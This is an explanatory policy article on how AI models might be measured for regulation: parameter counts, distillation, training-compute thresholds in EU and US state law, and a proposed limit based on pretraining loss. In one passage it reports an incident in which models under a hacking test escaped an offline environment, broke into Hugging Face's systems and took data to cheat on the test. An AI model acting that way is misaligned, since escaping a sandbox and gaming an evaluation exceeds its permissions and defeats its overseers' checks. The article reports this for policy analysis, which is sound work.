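Developers can also use a large model to train a small one, a technique called distillation. The small model learns to reproduce the large model's answers, or its probabilities for each next token, which is much easier than learning the same skill from raw text. Lambert thinks OpenAI probably improved GPT-4o by distilling GPT-4.5 into it. DeepSeek finished training V4.1-Flash with a version of distillation in which the small model writes its own attempts and a stronger teacher model corrects them token by token. An inspector who counted the small model's parameters would learn nothing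 about the teacher model, which might be in another building or already deleted. If a size limit applied only to new models, developers could still distill from the large ones they already had.

Longer reasoning can also make up for a model's smaller size. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as V4-Pro. DeepSeek reports that Flash reasons about as well as V4-Pro when given more time to think, but does slightly worse on factual knowledge and the most complex tasks.

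### How quickly small models catch up

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, put a number on the trend. They established how performance rises with size in a family of reference models, and then asked how large a reference model would have to be to match some other model's benchmark scores. Dividing that size by the other model's actual size gives its "capability density". A model with 7 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 14 billion has a density of 2. Among open models, the highest density grew exponentially:

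ln(highest density) = At + B, with A ≈ 0.007 per day

It therefore doubled every 99 days (ln 2 ÷ 0.007), or about 3.3 months. A later analysis of 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 found a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* from Tsinghua University. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given performance falls by a factor of almost 11 each year. To hold capability constant, a government that capped models at a trillion parameters would have to lower the cap to about 93 billion after one year and 9 billion after two.

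Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models, so it is only a rough estimate. The rate will also be too high if developers train small models on material that resembles the benchmarks. More recently, Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* found that the top score among open models that run on a MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 in 24 months on an index of several benchmarks. The article converts this into a doubling every 10.7 months, which would be meaningful only if a model scoring 40 were twice as capable as one scoring 20.

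Developers do not seem to have learned to compress factual knowledge. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, points out that a better method can fit more reasoning skill into the same parameters, but a model cannot deduce the year an obscure museum opened and has to store it. Earlier studies suggest that models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Li tested open models on more than 1,300 questions about such obscure facts. Among 100 of these models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones were not statistically significantly more accurate than older ones of the same size. Accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, while the densing law predicts 1.29.

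Size is still a decent proxy for how much a model remembers, and total parameters predict this better than active parameters. DeepSeek's claim that the base version of V4.1-Flash matches the base version of V4-Pro on world knowledge looks like an exception, though the lookup tables may explain part of the match. Memory matters less once a model can search the web.

### Confirming a size that nobody has published

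OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the developers whose model sizes matter most, rarely disclose how many parameters their leading models have. Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) is an exception, reporting a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active. Anyone can count the parameters of DeepSeek's models because the company publishes the models.

Li's quiz can be used to estimate undisclosed model sizes from outside, because across 93 open models of known size, scores rise by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, but the 90% interval runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. A developer under a size cap could also easily lower its model's estimate by training the model to admit ignorance more often. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is estimated at 892 billion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 at 236 billion.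 Li doesn't believe that the model shrank, and attributes the drop to a greater tendency to decline to answer.

Inspectors would therefore need access to the file that holds the parameters. They could not work out the number of parameters from the file's size alone, because developers store parameters at different precisions. A trillion parameters take up two terabytes at 16 bits each and half a terabyte at 4 bits. Inspectors would have to read the file's structure and count the parameters. The file is also the most valuable thing a spy could steal from a developer, so inspectors would probably have to work on the developer's premises and take away only the parameter count.

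Next they would have to confirm that this file is the model in use. They could run it on prompts they choose and compare its answers with those customers receive. Li cites a study that did this for 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 of them gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's original. Such a comparison can expose a substitute but not a larger model that the developer keeps for its own staff.

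### Why one model's capability is not a country's advantage

Governments could measure the best model in each country exactly and still not know which country was ahead. The best model matters most for jobs that no weaker model can do at all, such as finding a flaw in a well-defended network. For most other work, the number of copies a country can run matters at least as much. Copying a model file costs almost nothing, but every running copy needs chips. In February 2025, OpenAI had its largest model yet, GPT-4.5, but not enough chips to serve it.

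Suppose countries A and B have the same chips, which can perform 10^20 useful operations per second. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. A's model has ten times as many active parameters as B's and succeeds more often. B's model has to reason four times as long about each job.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 200 billion | 20 billion |
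| Operations per token | 4 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^10 |
| Tokens per second | 250 million | 2.5 billion |
| Tokens per job | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Jobs attempted per second | 2,500 | 6,250 |
| Success rate | 80% | 60% |
| Jobs completed per second | 2,000 | 3,750 |

B completes almost twice as many jobs as A, despite using a smaller and worse model. This assumes that someone can easily separate B's 3,750 successes from its 2,500 failures, which is realistic for software that has to pass a test but much less so for intelligence analysis. With half the chips, B would complete 1,875 jobs per second and fall behind A. Running more copies also doesn't help with jobs that B's model can't do at all.

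A lead in capability also has to last long enough to be useful. Epoch AI found that it takes less than a year for abilities first seen in the best models to reach open models that run on a personal computer. A country eight months ahead could use that time to repair its own software or to break into its rival's. If it does neither, the lead may end without having made much difference.

Rivals also can't measure the lead by comparing products. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024, so the model would have existed for about five months before its public release. Lambert suspects OpenAI used it during that time to help train other models. A government that kept its best model for its own agencies might never release it.

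Secret methods are even harder to inspect, because an engineer can memorize one and take it to another country. A better training method lets a country get more out of every chip it owns. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, according to the newsletter Transformer, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" a result. DeepSeek gives up some of the advantage of secret methods by publishing its designs in detail.

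How much a country gains from AI ultimately depends on whether its companies and armed forces use the models. In 1940 France's tanks were as good as Germany's or better, but few had radios, and commanders scattered many of them among the infantry. Similarly, an army that has connected a mediocre model to its logistics and trained its officers to use it could get more from AI than one with a brilliant model that only a research office can use.

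### What size is still good for

The best argument for measuring size is that it limits where a model can run and affects what it costs to serve. All of a model's parameters normally have to fit in fast memory, including the experts that are idle at any given moment. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* reports that Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that Meta released in October 2026, runs on two desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. If Lambert's guess about GPT-4.5 is right, then at one byte per parameter, the parameters of a single copy would fill the memory of 63 to 88 H100 chips, and anyone who stole the model would need a small data centre to run it.

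Developers also know a model's size before training begins, so a rule that models above 2 trillion parameters may run only in registered data centres would be fairly practical. The rule would make a stolen model harder to use, but it would do little to control a smaller model with the same capabilities a year later.

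## The 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds: training compute as a legal measure

Model size doesn't account for how much text a model learned from. Training compute accounts for both size and text, and lawmakers have mostly chosen it as their proxy. The European Union set a threshold of 10^25 operations. The US government set one of 10^26 in 2023 and has since dropped it, but California and New York still use 10^26.

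### What the laws require

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What a developer above it must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents | In force; duties began in August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Report training plans, security measures and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
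| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish safety documents, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Publish a safety plan, report incidents | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect in January 2027 |

The European law uses training compute as a proxy for capability. Article 51 concerns models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them, though the developer can still try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria to consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results, the tools a model can use and how many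 people and businesses use it. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations, which no known model had reached at the time. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, since a small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. The AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules, also used 10^26 operations to identify "controlled models" (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The Trump administration dropped those rules too.

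California's law has no equivalent of Annex XIII, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a "frontier model" there, however capable it is. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and face fines of up to $1 million per violation. A California State Assembly committee analysis records that the bill's supporters answered its opponents by narrowing an earlier draft, excluding models below the compute threshold and raising the revenue line from $100 million.

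New York's law uses the same 10^26 threshold, and Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Why more compute usually means a better model

The thresholds rest on scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's error falls as developers spend more on training. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that pretraining loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased compute, with some of their trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. DeepMind's Chinchilla formula gives a later version of the same relation. For any amount of compute C, a developer can choose the number of parameters and tokens that makes the loss as low as possible. Substituting that choice into the formula leaves

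loss = E + k × C^(−αβ/(α+β))

where k is a constant. With DeepMind's values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponent is about −0.154. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 30% of the avoidable loss, the part above E. A model trained in the best proportions would have a loss of about 1.91 at 10^24 operations, 1.85 at 10^25 and 1.80 at 10^26, and no amount of compute would bring it below 1.69.

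Loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, with no sudden change at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Lawmakers picked round numbers near or above the compute used to train the largest models of the day. The relationship between compute and loss also depends on how a model is built, so a developer with better data or a better design needs less compute to reach the same loss.

### Two ways to count the operations

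Someone who knows a model's design can count from the design. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. That is where the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens comes from. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, roughly the figures for Meta's Llama 3 70B, it gives

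6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

which is under the European line. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 15.6 trillion tokens, comes to 3.8 × 10^25 and is over it. For a mixture of experts, only the parameters active for each token go into the formula.

Someone who knows the hardware can count from the chips instead, by multiplying their number, their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice (the utilisation) and the length of the run. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, give

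10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds = 3.1 × 10^25 operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes both methods and suggests comparing their results to check what a developer declares. This can be tried on DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, because the Chinese lab DeepSeek published the inputs. The model uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek also reported 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining. At 10^15 operations per second per chip and 40% utilisation, that gives 3.8 × 10^24 operations, so the two counts agree fairly well.

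The two estimates agree partly because 40% was a lucky guess. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which its chips can process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. An inspector who knew this and assumed 40% of the faster speed would have got 7.7 × 10^24 operations, more than double the count from the design. None of the laws gives less weight to an 8-bit operation, although it takes about half as much chip time as a 16-bit one.

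The error grows when the developer publishes nothing. Epoch AI's outside estimate for GPT-4.5 was 86 million to 396 million chip-hours, which at 40% utilisation is 1.2 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The whole range is above 10^26, so the uncertainty doesn't affect whether the model crossed that threshold, but it would leave unclear whether the model exceeded a treaty cap of 3 × 10^26. Both methods also assume that their inputs are true, which inspectors would have to establish separately.

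### What belongs in the total

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation used for training". When the Act was being drafted, pretraining made up 90–99% of the total, according to an article by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team, so the word "cumulative" made little difference. It matters more now because developers generate training data with other models, distil large models into small ones, and let models make millions of attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning.

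In a hypothetical example, a developer pretrains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. A larger model with 500 billion active parameters generated 4 trillion of those tokens. During RL, the smaller model then generates 12 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on all of them.

| What the inspector adds | Operations added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
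| Pretraining | 6.0 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| Adjusting parameters in RL | 3.6 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Writing the attempts in RL | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Writing the synthetic data | 4.0 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Training the larger model on 30 trillion tokens | 9.0 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 |

Depending on where the inspector stops, this model is under both thresholds, over the European one, or over both.

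The laws differ in which compute they count toward the threshold. A recital in the AI Act includes pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. California's definition covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Biden's order did not count synthetic data generation, as Epoch AI points out, and compute thresholds generally leave out the training of the teacher model in distillation. New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, addressed distillation by also covering models that a developer distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. The governor signed the bill only after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law.

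Counting the teacher's training compute in full also produces absurd results. If one large model is used to train fifty small ones, the teacher's 9 × 10^25 operations count toward each of the fifty, even one small enough to run on a phone. If the teacher belongs to another company, the developer may not know the figure at all. Microsoft, for instance, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write training data for its small model phi-4. Epoch AI estimates that generating phi-4's synthetic data took about 25% as much compute as its pretraining.

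Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters, unless a written criterion excludes it. That is probably the right default for a rule that developers will try to get around. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, learned board games by playing against itself, so much of its computation went into playing games rather than adjusting parameters. A rule that counted only the adjustments would have missed the computation spent on play, and reinforcement learning for language models now works in a similar way.

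### The case for using compute as a filter

Few defenders of compute thresholds think that compute measures danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) proposes that regulators use the thresholds to find models that may be risky. The regulator would then require a notification and an evaluation, and the results would determine which safeguards the developer needs.

Erben, Heim and colleagues list four advantages of using training compute as a legal measure. Compute correlates with capability. Developers can estimate it before training and know it before release. Outsiders may be able to check it without seeing the model, for example by asking the company that rented out the chips. It also correlates with cost, so the burden falls on companies that can afford it. They recommend aiming the threshold at the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than at a fixed level of capability.

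Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes a practical argument for compute thresholds. Judging models by their actual risks requires testing them first, and testing every new model would mean thousands of expensive evaluations, most of them on models that clearly can't do anything dangerous. This would hurt start-ups most. The obvious alternatives to compute, such as the number of users, are often available only after release.

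This is a strong argument as long as the dangerous models are among those above the line.

### Where the filter leaks

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a fixed threshold. In one of her examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B within a year. By the formula above, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train and Llama about 7 × 10^23. Governor Gavin Newsom made a related complaint in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill.

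Defenders of thresholds can answer that Hooker compared models from different generations. In any given year, the most capable models had also used the most compute, which is enough for a threshold to work as a filter. Hooker also proposed thresholds that move each year with the distribution of models, so the two sides disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest.

Epoch AI's article raises three further problems. One is that some operations improve a model more than others. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, at its high setting, scored 77% on the GPQA Diamond science test, while GPT-4o, which OpenAI probably built it on, scored 48%. The extra training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and Epoch thinks that using the same amount for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. Some of the gain also came from letting o1 reason for longer. Regulators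 could give reinforcement learning operations more weight, but nobody knows how much, and the right weight probably depends on how good the pretrained model is.

The second problem Epoch identifies is that the usual count leaves out some computation, such as distillation. A careful definition can fix part of this, but it leads to arguments like the one over the invented model above.

The remaining problem is that a model's abilities also depend on the tools and computation available to it after training. *More compute, more capability*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that raising the limit on how much computation AI agents may use during a test changes their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. This matters less if a training-compute threshold is used only to select models for evaluation, because evaluators can give those models tools and a large compute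 budget. If the threshold is a cap agreed between rival states, no evaluation follows, and the agreement does not cover the extra capability.

DeepSeek-V3 was an early warning that the filter could miss an important model. It was trained with 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold, and performed about as well as GPT-4o on many benchmarks. A month later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that roughly matched o1. In an experimental version, R1-Zero, reinforcement learning raised the score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, and Epoch estimates that this training used about a fifth as much compute as V3's pretraining. The total was still around 4 × 10^24 operations. The Commission could have designated a model like this under Annex XIII, but someone would first have had to notice that it was good, and the filter is meant to flag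 such models.

### How fast the same capability gets cheaper

V3 was below the threshold mainly because DeepSeek's methods were better than those of 2023. Researchers express this kind of algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a given result falls each year, and their estimates vary a good deal.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law with a term for the year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues instead used test scores from many overlapping benchmarks to place models on a single scale. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls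 about sixfold a year. A faster decline would be expected with this method, because benchmarks also reflect gains from RL and other training after pretraining, which pretraining loss leaves out.

The table converts these rates into the time a developer needs to get 10^26 operations' worth of capability out of 10^25.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
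| Halving every 14 months | 1.8-fold | 47 months |
| Halving every 8 months | 2.8-fold | 27 months |
| Halving every 5 months | 5.3-fold | 17 months |
| Benchmark scale | 6-fold | 15 months |

The last row is log(10) ÷ log(6) = 1.29 years. On that estimate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, less than DeepSeek-V3 used. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed in its accounts, the cost of the run would fall from about $140 million to $4 million over those two years. An older projection by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which also included cheaper hardware, was that the cost of any given capability would fall a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold a year.

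Researchers disagree about whether a single rate can describe algorithmic progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tried to reproduce the gains of 2012 to 2023 by training small models with and without the main inventions of the period. Earlier work implied a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Their experiments accounted for less than tenfold, and adding other inventions from the literature still left the total below a hundredfold. Most of the missing gain depended on scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has only a modest advantage over its predecessor in small models, but the advantage grows with compute. Progress has therefore been much slower for small models than for large ones, which is mildly good news for regulators worried about small secret projects. It also means that nobody should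 apply the sixfold figure to every threshold.

Still, even by the slowest estimate in the table, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls from the American threshold to the European one in four years. A treaty lasting ten years would need a way to lower its limit, and the parties would have to agree on the rate. They would be arguing over estimates that range from 1.8 to 6, and each side would know which value suited it.

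### Most of the new Claude models were under the line

In early 2025 people expected large models to pass 10^26 soon and to stay above it. Willison quotes a correction that the business professor Ethan Mollick added to an article that March. Anthropic had told Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger.

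On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that public estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high, and that recent gains in capability have come mainly from algorithmic progress. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, is the physicist whose scaling laws made compute look like a good proxy.

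The figure includes RL, according to a discussion on the forum LessWrong under the post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Anthropic said "most", and Vladimir Nesov points out in the discussion that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more, which seems likely. If so, a filter at 10^26 would still catch the best models but miss several that are close behind.

The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

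That incident is the most serious test the thresholds have had. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in an environment meant to have no internet access. The models found an unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages and used it to reach the internet. They then used other flaws together with login credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took information that would let them cheat on the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped them. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21, 2026, and named GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype among the models involved.

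McCandlish's claim about this case is hard to confirm, because OpenAI trained the models and McCandlish says that Anthropic does not know other developers' training figures. Besides the compute threshold, California's law sets a high bar for the incidents that developers must report, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains. A break-in that hurt nobody could fall below that bar even if the model were well above 10^26. OpenAI proposed amending the law to require developers to monitor models for this sort of conduct during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That would close the gap in reporting but would not cover models below the compute threshold.

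Anthropic called the 10^26 threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. Anthropic deserves some credit for sincerity in asking for a rule that would cover more of its own models, although the duties are mostly paperwork it already does.

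The disclosure is a bigger problem for treaties than for California. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 25,000 chips running for four months, and 10^25 take 2,500 chips over the same period. backslashN worries that plans for international agreements assumed monitors could watch every cluster large enough to matter, and that this may already be false. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If the best models took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods have since become three times as efficient, a developer copying them still needs about 10^26. These are guesses by people outside the labs, and the disclosure showed how far off such guesses can be.

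### Whether to raise the line or lower it

Commentators agree that the thresholds need updating, but disagree on whether to raise or lower them. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26. Epoch AI also concludes from its own projections that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Anthropic wants California to lower its threshold to a tenth of the present value.

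Regulators disagree about how to update a compute threshold because they use it for different purposes. A regulator who wants to examine only the most advanced models should raise the threshold as developers train with more compute. One who thinks a certain level of hacking skill is dangerous in anybody's hands should lower it as models need less compute to reach that level. A single threshold can't serve both purposes, and within a few years they could require thresholds a hundred times apart.

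A relative threshold is one way to serve the first aim. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and expect it to catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year, close to the number that Erben and colleagues recommend. But applying the rule requires knowing the size of the largest run, which developers usually keep secret. If outsiders have overestimated Claude's training compute, they have probably overestimated other models' too, in which case forecasts of how many models will cross the fixed thresholds are also too high.

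Compute alone can't really meet the second aim. The European approach sets a presumption at one threshold but lets regulators designate models below it, so it can at least cover a dangerous model trained with little compute. Some versions of SB 1047 similarly extended coverage to models whose capabilities matched those of models above the threshold. Transformer calls that clause a fudge but reasonably defends it, since a court can deal with a vague word more easily than with a precise number that has become meaningless.

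Compute may also be a better measure of what a company can do than of what one model can do. Kaplan still describes it as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need it for the experiments that produce better methods. A per-model threshold does not count those experiments, and McCandlish argues that rules should also account for how fast AI is speeding up research.

California is considering a limit of this kind. A report that state agencies published on November 16, 2026, recommends mandatory standards, independent evaluators, an emergency power to shut models down, and authority to cap recursive self-improvement. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as AI designing its own successor without human input. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid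 plan to stop rogue AI*, the state would cap it by limiting how much computing power a company can devote to AI systems that do AI research. The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature, which returns on December 7, adopts them. If it does, inspectors won't have to decide whose operations went into which model, but they will have to tell research apart from ordinary customer traffic on the same chips. That will be difficult because an AI agent improving a training program looks a lot like one fixing a customer's software.

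## OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss, and Anthropic's reply

A limit on training compute allows more capable models each time someone finds a better training method. A limit on what the compute achieves would not have this problem. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in an essay titled *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers agree on limits of this kind, based on pretraining loss and other measurements. OpenAI also published its loss figures going back to GPT-3.5, though developers usually treat such figures as trade secrets. On December 4, Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

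### What log-perplexity measures

OpenAI reports pretraining loss as log-perplexity. To measure it, a tester takes a text that the model has never seen, feeds it in, and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Suppose the text is a three-token fragment of a program, and the model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative logarithms are 0.105, 0.693 and 1.386, and their average is 0.73. Perplexity is e^0.73, or about 2.1, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have an average of 0. Confident mistakes raise the average sharply. If the model had given the last token a probability of 0.01, the average would have been 1.80.

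OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its own internal code as the test text, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Private code is a good choice because it is unlikely to be in the training data. If the test text resembled the training text too closely, a model that had only memorized more would appear more capable.

On this test GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and GPT-6.2 Astra about 0.76. The typical probability (geometric mean) they assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. The differences look small for models so far apart in ability because many tokens in a program, such as closing brackets and repeated variable names, are easy enough that even GPT-3.5 could guess them. Much of the remaining error comes where a good guess requires working out what the program is for.

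### Pachocki's argument

Pachocki sees pretraining as building a compressor. A model that predicts text well can store it compactly, since a token the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to record and one it gives 1/16 takes four. In his account, pretraining creates a model's abilities and reinforcement learning mostly brings them out.

He supports this with the history of OpenAI's models. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of written reasoning, which prompted OpenAI to develop reasoning models. The advances in hacking and mathematics came at scores below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and the breakthroughs began when it switched to a model at about 0.76. Nobody set out to teach each of these abilities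 separately, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted the score at which each would appear. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks current tests may not measure them.

Log-perplexity can provide a continuous record of this kind from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but benchmarks can't. Giving GPT-2 a modern benchmark would make little sense, and GPT-4 scored near the maximum on most of the benchmarks from GPT-2's time.

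Pretraining loss also reflects algorithmic progress, because a developer with a better method reaches a lower loss with the same compute. Even Kaplan considers total training compute a much worse guide to capability than loss. Engineers track the loss throughout pretraining, so a developer can stop a run when the loss reaches the limit, before RL has turned the model into a capable agent.

Pachocki's main worry is that AI will soon speed up research on pretraining. He finds it conceivable that AI could produce a rapid series of pretraining discoveries as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring could keep up. He therefore wants developers to set a first shared limit and commit not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring,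 the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he did not propose a value for the first limit or a date.

There may not be much time to choose a limit. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, analysed the figures within two days. Its paper, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), estimates that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. OpenAI had an unreleased model at 0.732 in November. At the new rate, it would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later and 0.68 after four months, whereas reaching 0.70 at the old rate would have taken about a year and a half. Pachocki attributes the acceleration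 mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and a smaller part of it to automation.

The history suggests that lower loss caused the new abilities, but it can't show this. The newsletter thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics results but objects that nearly everything about AI models improves over time, so any two measures will appear to move together. In the same figures, loss also hardly changed for a long stretch. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart and have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 was far more useful.

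### The weaknesses Pachocki concedes

Pachocki lists four problems with the measure. Developers use different test and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Log-perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It leaves out progress made after pretraining, most obviously the large gains from reasoning. Finally, nobody knows how low it can go.

Governments choosing a limit wouldn't know how big an advance a given drop in loss represents, because the floor, which corresponds to the term E in DeepMind's formula, is unknown. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 on OpenAI's code would remove 38% of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.60, but only 13% if it is 0.30. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly near the floor, while each small gain brings a larger jump in intelligence. That would make a limit hardest to set where a mistake would have the most serious consequences.

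According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers have also pointed out that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. People write many false things, and a model that predicts their writing well will predict the errors too.

### Why developers' scores are hard to compare

Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, has a loss of 0.237, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. These figures can't be compared directly, because the two companies ran their models on different text and may have used different units.

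The unit depends on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so a model with longer tokens has more to predict each time and gets a worse score. One can remove this effect by measuring the loss in bits per byte (a byte is one character of ordinary English or code). The conversion is

log-perplexity = bits per byte × bytes per token × ln 2

Take a model that needs 0.27 bits to predict each byte:

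- If its tokens average 4 bytes, its log-perplexity is 0.27 × 4 × 0.693 = 0.75.
- If they average 3 bytes, it is 0.27 × 3 × 0.693 = 0.56.

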